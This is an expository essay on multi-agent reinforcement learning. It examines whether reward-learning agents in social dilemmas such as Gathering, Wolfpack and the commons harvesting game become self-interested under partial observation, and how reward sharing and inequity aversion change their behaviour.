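# Whether reward-learning agents become self-interested under partial observation

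## What self-interest and partial observation mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make larger rewards more likely. When several agents share an environment, and each has its own reward and observes only part of what is happening, they often end up taking from one another or failing to help even when helping would barely reduce their own reward. This behaviour looks selfish, but whether it is depends on what "selfish" means for such a program. Whether partial observation contributes to it depends on what the agents can't observe.

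### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent gets an observation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from observations to actions, to increase a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a default of γ = 0.99 for games of 1,000 steps, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its full value. An agent with a low γ may strip a fruit tree bare even when nobody else is there to eat from it, which is a sign of impatience rather than selfishness.

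One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a on observation o. After each step the agent shifts the estimate by a small fraction α of its error:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The rule has no term for other agents, which affect it only through r and o′.

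An agent that learns this way alongside others is an independent learner, meaning it treats them as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents on this assumption and describe it as a kind of bounded rationality, because neither agent reasons about how the other learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, points out that the assumption holds exactly while the other agents' policies stay fixed. It fails when all the agents learn at once, because the same action on the same observation then stops having the same consequences. So an independent learner can settle into bad behaviour simply because its estimates describe how its partner used to behave.

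### The formal model

The standard model for several agents with incomplete views is the partially observable stochastic game. In the version that Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, set out, it consists of:

- a number N of agents;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, with all agents choosing at the same time;
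- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a;
- a reward function Rⁱ(s, a, s′) for each agent i, which turns that move into a number for agent i alone;
- a set of observations for each agent i, and an observation function Oⁱ(s, o), the probability that agent i observes o when the state is s.

The observation function can limit an agent in two ways. It can be noisy, sometimes giving the agent the wrong reading, or it can give the same reading in several states. Full observation is the special case in which every agent's observation identifies the state.

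This list does not specify how much an agent remembers. Barfuss and Mann study agents that act on the current observation alone or on a short fixed history. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) uses policies that depend on the agent's whole record of observations, actions and rewards. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it. An agent that remembers nothing also cannot return a favour, however well it observes the present.

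A second agent also makes the uncertainty harder to handle. A lone agent can summarize its history as a belief, one probability for each possible state, and act on that. Garrido-Merchán explains that this no longer works with two agents. The first has to guess what the second has seen, because the second's next action depends on it, and the second has to make the same guess about the first.

When all the reward functions are equal, the model becomes a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). Returning the same reward to every agent takes one line of code, but it changes what counts as a solution. With separate rewards there is in general no best joint policy, only equilibria, meaning joint policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. With a shared reward there is a best joint policy, but agents can easily miss it because there are so many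 to search. By Garrido-Merchán's count, two agents with two possible observations per step already have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps. Agents in a Dec-POMDP cannot have a conflict of interest, so when they do badly, they lack information or have searched poorly.

### What an agent may fail to see

"Partial observation" covers at least three gaps in what an agent sees. It may not see the state of the world (for instance, whether a river upstream is dirty), the other agents' actions, or the other agents' rewards. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) grades learning problems by the last two. At the lowest level, the agent observes only its own reward. At the next level it also observes the others' actions, and at the one after that, their rewards too. At the highest level, it knows the complete reward function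 from the start.

Two other kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse with these, and a wider view removes neither. Barfuss and Mann distinguish uncertainty about the current state from strategic uncertainty, which is about what others will do. An agent that has seen everything so far still faces strategic uncertainty. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates imperfect information, where each player holds some private information, from incomplete information, where the players do not share knowledge of the rules. An agent may see the whole map and still have to learn by trying that a fruit patch picked clean never grows back.

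Researchers vary the three gaps separately. Barfuss and Mann obscure the state. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) concerns what agents know about their opponents. In the main experiments of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents see the entire state but not one another's rewards, while *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) assumes that agents see only part of the environment but know how much the others receive. A result about one gap may not carry over to another. The most common restriction, a small window around the agent, separates the gaps least well because it hides both distant resources and distant agents.

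### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect. The standard example has two players and one round. Leibo and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the agent's own reward first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

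Defecting earns the agent 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Either way, the agent gains 1 and the partner loses 3, so the pair's total falls from 6 when both cooperate to 4 when one defects and 2 when both do.

Does it help to know what the partner will do? Suppose the agent thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. The difference is 1 whatever p is. One could show the agent its partner's move in advance, or the partner's whole training history, and defection would remain the better reply. In a single round full observation does nothing to the incentive. (Repeated rounds are another matter, since an agent can then answer a defection, provided it can detect one.)

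That conclusion is specific to this matrix. Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma more broadly. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. There must also be at least one of two temptations, which they call greed and fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it, and fear means that mutual defection pays more than being exploited. The names refer to inequalities between payoffs, not to feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

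In the Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. When the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever p is above one half. An agent that would cooperate with a reliable partner may therefore defect if it cannot tell whether its partner is reliable, even though it would gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator. This makes dilemmas of fear a natural place to look for whether partial observation can cause selfish-looking behaviour by itself.

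### Selfish incentives, selfish behaviour and selfish dispositions

"Self-interested" has several meanings in this literature. Leibo and colleagues apply it to their learning agents at the outset. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent self-interested when it keeps all of its own reward and so aims to maximise that reward. In both cases the word describes how the experimenters assigned the rewards, so it would apply to the agents even before they had learned anything.

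An agent has an own-reward incentive when an action that harms or neglects others raises its own reward. We can identify this incentive from the payoff table without running an agent. Selfish-looking behaviour appears in the record of play when the agent takes or withholds the benefit for any reason, even by mistake. Learned self-interest is a stronger claim, that the trained policy favours the agent's own payoff and continues to do so in new situations after training. If an agent defects in the matrix above, we have observed selfish-looking behaviour, and the payoffs show an own-reward incentive, but we can't infer from either what the agent would do in a new game where helping doesn't reduce its own reward.

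In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour more often than chance. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of too small a network, too little training or bad luck.

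The test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The state is the agent's previous move, which the agent cannot see. Steady cooperation averages 0 per round and steady defection averages −1/2, so there is an incentive to cooperate. For a learner with γ above 1/2, the later gain would outweigh the immediate loss. The experimenters set γ = 0, so the learner counts only the current reward and should defect every time.

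A simple policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly, almost always defected. But in three of five runs, a Q-learner with γ = 0 kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. This agent mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, where rewards were higher, and defected in rounds that followed defection. Its value estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close. Adding an outer training loop that replaced the worse-scoring of many parallel learners with copies of the better ones also produced cooperation, without changing the rewards.

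The Q-learner makes this mistake because it cannot see its previous move. If it could, it could compare the two actions within each state, and defection gives 1/2 more reward in both. In this case, then, the hidden state led the learner away from the action with the higher immediate reward. That would not count as altruism, because there was no one else in the game. By the same standard, a learner that comes to defect through similar confusion has not thereby become self-interested.

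### Reasons to expect a yes

The simplest argument that such agents will become selfish is based on the update rule. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* describes reinforcement learning as adjusting an agent's behaviour using only its own reward. An action that gives the agent 1 and reduces its neighbour's reward by 3 therefore counts as plus 1. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes the expected result in social dilemmas, where independent learning often leads to greedy behaviour and mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives.

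This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on what the agent observes. The action would still earn +1 if the agent could see its neighbour's loss perfectly. If the argument explains the selfish behaviour in some experiment, then the reward structure caused that behaviour, and we should expect agents that see everything to behave in much the same way.

A different argument does depend on what agents cannot see, and it applies even to agents with identical goals. It came up in a forum discussion of *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) and the posts that preceded it. Harris and simonsdsuo placed a "human" and an "AI" agent in small grid mazes and calculated how valuable each position was to each agent, averaged over many possible goals. When the two agents' goals were statistically unrelated, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, with a correlation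 of about −0.54 for short-sighted agents in a 31-cell maze. When the goals were identical, every position had the same value for both agents.

A commenter asked whether that harmony would last if the agents could not fully observe each other. In the example, two agents want exactly the same house built, and each knows enough to build it but cannot tell what is going on inside the other. Each might decide to protect itself because the house could come out wrong if it were destroyed, then gather resources for that protection, and eventually fight the other agent for them. The authors answered that their model hardly applies to this case. Their human agent learns as if no AI existed, and their AI agent then learns with full information about the human's fixed policy, so neither has to act on a guess about the other.

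The first half of the house-building argument seems right. An agent that cannot see its partner cannot count on it, and the Stag Hunt shows that this alone can make the cautious action better. The agents need not reason in words, because training will reinforce hoarding if hoarding raises reward. The step from caution to fighting is weaker. An agent that wants the same house as another builder sets back its own goal whenever it damages that builder or uses materials on defence, so conflict is worthwhile only if it thinks the other is quite likely to spoil the work. The argument mainly predicts hoarding and reluctance to rely on others, even in agents with no own-reward incentive.

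### What a shared reward changes

A simple reply to both arguments is to give every agent the same reward, so that each benefits from the others' success. If the two players in the matrix above split their total equally, mutual cooperation gives 3 each, one defection gives 2 each and mutual defection gives 1 each, so an agent gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The split doesn't have to be equal. Under the exchange rule that Willis and colleagues study, an agent in a two-player game keeps a fraction s of its own reward and receives a fraction 1 − s of its partner's. Defecting then changes the agent's total reward by s − 3(1 − s), which is a loss when s is below three quarters.

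This decisively answers the argument from the update rule, because in a Dec-POMDP no action can raise one agent's reward at another's expense. But the agents know no more than before, and they face a new difficulty because each agent's reward now depends on what everyone does. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* notes that unobserved behaviour by teammates can give an agent confusing reward signals. Willis and colleagues warn that a team reward can produce "lazy" agents, which let others do the work. This is a failure of credit assignment, the task of working out which action by which agent earned the reward, but from outside a lazy agent looks just like a free rider.

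Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which even perfect learners with a shared reward disregard useful information. A victim is behind one of two doors. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each must pick a door without consulting the other. They score 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of −20, following the signals yields −0.4 on average. The best the pair can do is 0, which they get by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door. With a penalty of −2, following the signals yields 5.36, close to the 6.0 available to a planner who sees both signals. Garrido-Merchán advises finding out the penalty for failing to coordinate before asking whether agents have learned to use what they see, because at −20 a pair that ignores its signals is behaving correctly.

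## Harvesting games in which each agent sees only its surroundings

For decades, researchers studied social dilemmas mainly through matrix games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent defects by choosing an action called "defect". Leibo and colleagues, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, thought these games left out too much, because cooperating in real dilemmas usually takes a long series of learned actions, and people have only partial information about the world and each other. In February 2017 they replaced the matrix with two small video games, Gathering and Wolfpack, in which agents had to learn to move around and collect things before they could do so considerately or selfishly. The games introduced partial observation along with space, movement and time. The experimenters included partial observation for realism and did not plan to vary it.

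Both games take place on a grid. Each agent receives a colour picture that covers 15 squares ahead of the agent and 10 to either side, but nothing behind. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. Its policy comes from a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(o, a) from the picture. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random. The share of random moves fell from 100 to 10 per cent over training. The network receives only the current picture, so the agent has no memory of what its partner did earlier.

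### Gathering

Two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An eaten apple comes back after a fixed number of steps, and the experimenters can make apples scarce by lengthening that delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits "tag" the other agent and take it out of the game for a while. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself while the other is out.

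Leibo and colleagues classed a policy as cooperative or defecting by how often it fired the beam while both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or where a tagged rival was removed for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

Frequent firing counts as defection only if the payoffs make the game a social dilemma. To check this, the experimenters treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors. They paired these policies and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear give agents a reason to defect. The greed arises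 because an agent that tags a peaceful rival gets all the apples to itself. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing a tagger never has time alone with the apples, whereas two agents that both tag tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some.

In Gathering, an agent can increase its own reward by tagging others, and the trained agents did tag. The evidence that they learned to be self-interested is weaker. The experimenters tested trained policies in settings other than those they were trained in, but they reported the rewards the policies earned there, not whether the aggressive ones kept trying to tag others when apples were plentiful.

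### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture, which rose with the bonus for a joint capture and with the radius. Some pairs learned to find each other and then hunt together. In others, the wolf that reached the prey first waited for its partner.

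The payoff tables from Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, which are dilemmas with greed but no fear. Lone hunting is an odd kind of selfishness, though, because a wolf earns more when its partner arrives in time to share the capture. Hunting alone saves it the time and effort of coordinating. A high rate of lone captures may therefore reflect the difficulty of meeting up more than any exploitation of one wolf by the other.

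### Patience, experience and network size

In a further experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules the same and varied the discount factor, the number of recent steps each agent learned from (the default 100,000 or 1,000,000), and the number of units in its network.

| Change to the learner | Tagging in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
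| Larger store of experience | less | fewer |
| Larger network | more | fewer |

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. The effect of the discount factor may be surprising, since impatience makes a lone agent strip a tree. In Gathering, however, tagging takes time now but lets an agent collect apples later without interference, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents did not learn to defect. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more stored experience of the partner helps an agent dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate the hunt in Wolfpack.

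They explain the effect of network size by how hard each skill is to learn. Picking apples is easy and hitting a moving rival is hard, so in Gathering a larger network makes defection easier to learn. In Wolfpack the joint hunt is the harder skill. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's account for general readers, that larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity. The rewards and the view were the same for both sizes of network, so the rate of fire is partly a measure of skill, and a small network that rarely fires at its rival may just not have learned to aim well.

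### The commons game

Later in 2017, a group at the same laboratory studied shared resources that can run out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game, often called Harvest in later work, in which several agents (twelve in some experiments) collect apples worth 1 each. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and learns by the same method as before, with γ = 0.99. One hit from a "time-out beam" removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, neither agent is rewarded or penalized for the hit itself.

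What is new is the regrowth. At each step, an empty apple square regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In a plus-shaped patch of five apple squares, far from any other apples, each square is within two squares of the rest. If only one apple is left, each of the four empty squares regrows with probability 0.01 per step, so the patch produces 0.04 apples per step on average. An agent that eats the last apple gets a reward of 1, and the patch produces nothing more until the game resets. If everyone leaves that apple and eats only new ones as they appear, the group collects about 20 apples over the next 500 steps. A patch kept at three apples produces about 50 over the same period, because its two empty squares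 each regrow with probability 0.05 per step.

The same arithmetic shows why an agent might eat the last apple anyway. With γ = 0.99, a lone agent should value the stream of new apples at 0.04 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …), or about 4, and the apple in front of it at 1, so it should wait. If four agents share the stream equally, each share is worth slightly less than 1, so eating is the better choice for each of them even if the other three hold back. With twelve agents, a share is worth about a third of an apple. If a rival is about to take the apple, leaving it is worth nothing. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which uses a variant of the game with separate patches, calls the last apple in a patch "endangered" and notes that sparing it is worthwhile only if all the players abstain.

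#### Four measures of a group

An agent's own reward is a poor guide to what is happening in such a game, because every agent can become a better harvester while all of them collect less. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the group:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N ΣᵢRⁱ), where N is the number of agents and Rⁱ is agent i's total reward for the episode. It equals 1 when all rewards are equal and 1/N when one agent gets everything. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75.
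- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps, an even harvest scores about 500, and a group that finishes all the apples by step 200 must score below 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, that is, not in a time-out. With twelve agents and no tagging it is 12.

#### Collapse and recovery

On a large open map, the agents went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across, and efficiency was near its peak. Over about 900 episodes they learned to head for dense clusters of apples and stopped using the beam, which did not benefit them while apples were plentiful.

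The agents then became so good at harvesting that, during the tragedy phase, they had taken all the apples by about step 500, and none could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability climbed slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling. The improvement came from tagging rather than restraint. The agents learned that tagging a competitor pays when apples are scarce, and then began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. With some agents always in a time-out, fewer were eating, and the apples lasted the whole episode. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the result as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors. If selfishness is judged by depletion, it peaked in the tragedy phase, but if it is judged by tagging, it peaked later,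 when the group was doing well.

Several variations support this explanation. Sustainability ended up considerably lower without the beam. When only one agent in twelve could tag, it took over a small territory, kept a healthy stock of apples there and earned more than the other eleven, who mostly exhausted the rest of the map. When walls left each region with a single entrance, agents could shut others out more easily and rewards became more unequal.

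Perolat and colleagues also measured the incentive directly, by mixing policies that tag with policies that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the rest of the group did, so each agent's own reward gave it a strong incentive to tag. But the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers.

Recovery from the tragedy is less robust than the collapse into it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduced the pattern with deep Q-networks, but agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) stayed in the tragedy phase, even with different settings and prolonged training. Both types of agent had the same rewards, so whether a group gets out of the tragedy depends on the learning algorithm as well as the incentives.

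### The missing comparison with a full view

Every agent in these experiments had a partial view and an individual reward. Neither study included a version of the same game in which agents could see the whole map, so the experiments can't show that partial observation caused the selfish-looking behaviour.

These experiments show that a partial view and an individual reward are not enough to produce self-interested behavior. In Gathering, agents with the same field of view ranged from peaceful to aggressive as the supply of apples changed. Perolat and colleagues also trained a lone agent in the commons game, and it learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting its apples, despite its limited view. Its map was smaller than the groups' map, so the comparison is imperfect, but depletion was still possible, since even an agent moving at random could sometimes eat every apple. Competitors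 and scarcity both affected behavior. Whether the partial view also did is still open.

Partial observation probably mattered little to the depletion in the commons game. Regrowth depends on apples within two squares, and an agent facing a small patch can see all of them. In the example above, an agent that shares its patch with eleven others does better to eat the last apple even if it knows everything about the map and can trust the others to hold back. Perolat and colleagues make a similar point from economic theory, that even an agent able to foresee the depletion could not prevent it by restraining itself alone. A full view might help where there are few competitors, since an agent that could see that nobody was coming could safely wait. It might also worsen the depletion by showing every agent where the last apples are.

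Even if these agents could see the whole map, they could not reward or punish one another later, because they have no memory. In the commons game, each agent also sees all the others in the same red, so even a full view would not let it identify which one ate the last apple. If widening the view changed nothing, agents that had memory and could tell one another apart might still behave better.

Wolfpack is a more promising place to look for an effect of partial observation. A wolf that has found the prey should wait only if its partner is likely to arrive, and it cannot see a partner outside its window. Some of the payoff tables were Stag Hunts, so uncertainty about its partner could be enough to make the wolf hunt alone. A version in which the wolves could see the whole map would have been easy to run and quite informative.

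Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, which Perolat and colleagues cite, had already compared full and limited views in an experiment with people. Twenty-three groups of five students collected tokens on a shared grid. Each token was worth two cents, and tokens grew back only next to other tokens. In some groups, students saw the whole grid and everyone on it, while in others each student saw only what was within six cells of them. Each group played six four-minute periods, three of them with a text chat beforehand.

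Among groups that started without chat, those with the limited view did better in the first period and used up the tokens more slowly, though the difference was statistically weak (p = 0.08), with only eleven such groups. Janssen's explanation is that most people hold back as long as they expect others to, and with a limited view they take longer to notice that somebody is grabbing tokens. The advantage did not last. In periods without chat, the limited-view groups' harvest fell by about 30 tokens each time, while the full-view groups showed only a small decline, which could have been chance. Chat raised the harvest by about 52 tokens per period with a full view but only about 20 with a limited one. People were also more willing to take isolated tokens when nobody was near enough to see them do it.

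For people, the view affected selfish-looking behaviour, and the direction of the effect changed over time. This is hard to apply to the 2017 agents because Janssen's explanation relies on expectations about others and on promises that people can check when they have a full view. A deep Q-network that acts on a single picture has neither. The limited view also hid both tokens and people, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

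After 2017, much of the work on these games changed the rewards, either by making agents averse to unequal outcomes, as in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues), or by having them exchange rewards, among other changes. Current test suites still use the original design. *SocialJax* (2025), for example, defines its games by partial observation and individual rewards, although it also trains agents on a common reward. The closest result to the missing experiment with learning agents came only in October 2026, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, where plain independent learners depleted the resources in a version of the commons game early in each episode even though they could see the entire map.

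## Sharing rewards between agents while leaving their view unchanged

Researchers can separate the effect of a partial view from that of individual rewards by giving agents a full view, or by keeping the view unchanged and changing whose rewards each agent learns from. If agents begin to show restraint after the second change, the partial view alone did not make restraint impossible.

### The self-interest level

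Under reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent i earns rᵢ in the game, it learns from

r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

At s = 1 agents keep all of their own reward, and at s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average, which is a team reward. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperating is still each one's best choice whatever the others do, so a high level means that a little sharing is enough. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for games small enough to write out as a payoff table.

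In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, exchange changes only the two outcomes in which the players act differently:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | s = 1 | s = 3/4 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects on a cooperator | 4s | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 4(1 − s) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows give the same threshold found earlier for this game. When s is below 3/4, cooperating is the better reply to either move. At exactly 3/4, the agent does equally well whether or not it cooperates, so the level is 3/4.

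The Stag Hunt has a level of 2/3. Without exchange, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is likely to cooperate too. With exchange, cooperating with a defector earns 3(1 − s) instead of 0, which exceeds the 1 from mutual defection when s is below 2/3. The agent then no longer needs to predict what its partner will do, so sharing rewards can solve a problem caused by missing information. If sharing restores cooperation in a larger game, this shows that the agents were able to cooperate with the view they had, but that view may still have contributed to their failure to cooperate before sharing.

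*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses a related measure, the smallest α for which adding α times the group's total reward to each agent's own makes the best outcome an equilibrium. For these two-player games, α is (T − R)/(2R − T) when T > R, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, α is 1/2. Each agent then weights its own reward by 3/2 and its partner's by 1/2, the same three-to-one ratio as when it keeps 3/4 of its reward under exchange. In the Stag Hunt, α is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the third of its reward that each agent gives up under exchange serves only to protect against an unreliable partner.

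Larger groups need more sharing. Suppose defecting still gains an agent 1 and costs the others 3 in total, spread evenly. With n agents, each receives a smaller share of every other agent's reward, so the most an agent can keep of its own reward without gaining from defection falls to 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/3 for seven. If each agent's choice affects only one neighbour, three agents can again keep 3/4, provided each gives the remaining quarter to the agent whose choice affects it.

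Sharing rewards among independent parties requires a reward that everyone values equally and a binding agreement before play, but experimenters running a simulation can just rewrite the reward function.

### Estimating the level in harvesting games

A video game has too many policies to list in a payoff table, so the 2025 paper by Willis and colleagues estimates the level by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Commons Harvest is a seven-agent version of the commons game. In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only while a river is fairly clean, and they earn nothing directly for cleaning it. Externality Mushrooms has five agents and several kinds of mushroom. Each agent has its own network with memory, trained by PPO, and receives the same kind of observation at every value of s.

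The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add more until the game is full, with each agent learning only from its own reward. This teaches them how the game works before they have to deal with a crowd.
2. Continue training the same policies while lowering s in stages, from about 0.77 to 1/7 in the seven-agent games. Each stage lasts 18 million steps.
3. Record the group's total reward at the end of each stage and find the value of s with the highest average.
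4. Take as s\* the largest s whose average is not significantly worse than the best one.

Starting from policies with no exchange makes the test harder. If even those policies become cooperative, the result is less likely to depend on favorable initial policies.

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples going in all five runs without any exchange. With five to seven agents, they ate everything early. Lowering s then gave these average totals:

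| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent in a group of seven still values its own apple two and a half times as much as another agent's.

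Each lower value of s also came with more training, so the table alone can't rule out that the agents just needed longer. In a separate test, the experimenters went back to policies that had only played alone and trained groups of them at a fixed s. Groups without exchange did not become cooperative, while groups at the estimated level did. Groups that kept slightly more of their own reward than that level also became cooperative but took longer, which means that the threshold depends partly on where training starts. The estimates also rest on five runs per game and a single learning algorithm.

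Even so, this is good evidence that the reward structure affects depletion in Commons Harvest. The agents' total reward more than doubled when s fell from 0.46 to 0.29, although their view did not change.

Seven agents with a team reward still collected less together than one agent had collected alone. All seven would have received more reward if six had stood in an empty corner and let the seventh harvest. Selfishness can't explain the shortfall, because the team reward gave them identical interests. Willis and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

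Externality Mushrooms shows that agents can behave in a way that looks selfish even when selfish incentives don't favour it. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. Agents trained directly in the full game ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. This made green the better choice even for an agent maximising only its own reward. Agents trained with PPO in the full game didn't learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that began in smaller groups, where each agent gets a larger share of a green mushroom's reward, did learn it. Exchanging rewards brought no improvement, and when the experimenters mixed the two kinds of policy, they found that the game did not meet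 their definition of a social dilemma.

### Penalties for unequal rewards

An older approach lets agents keep their whole reward but penalises them when rewards are unequal. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from a model of human behaviour in economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here N is the number of agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the selfishness level.)

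The two weights have different effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 4 while its partner gets 0, so aversion to being ahead reduces its payoff to 4 − 4β. If β is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so it no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator. The game then becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, in which it again matters whether an agent can tell what its partner will do. Aversion to being behind makes being exploited even worse, because an agent that cooperates with a defector ends up with −4α, compared with 1 if it defects as well. No choice of the two weights makes cooperation the better reply to a defector, whereas exchange does.

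In video games, agents earn their rewards at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals of each agent's rewards, e ← γλe + r, where λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. They also showed every agent everyone's running total. This makes the experiment a less clean test than reward exchange, because it changes what the agents observe as well as what they learn from. Reward exchange also gives agents some information about others' rewards, but only through the training signal. Later work, such as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, builds social preferences without access to others' rewards.

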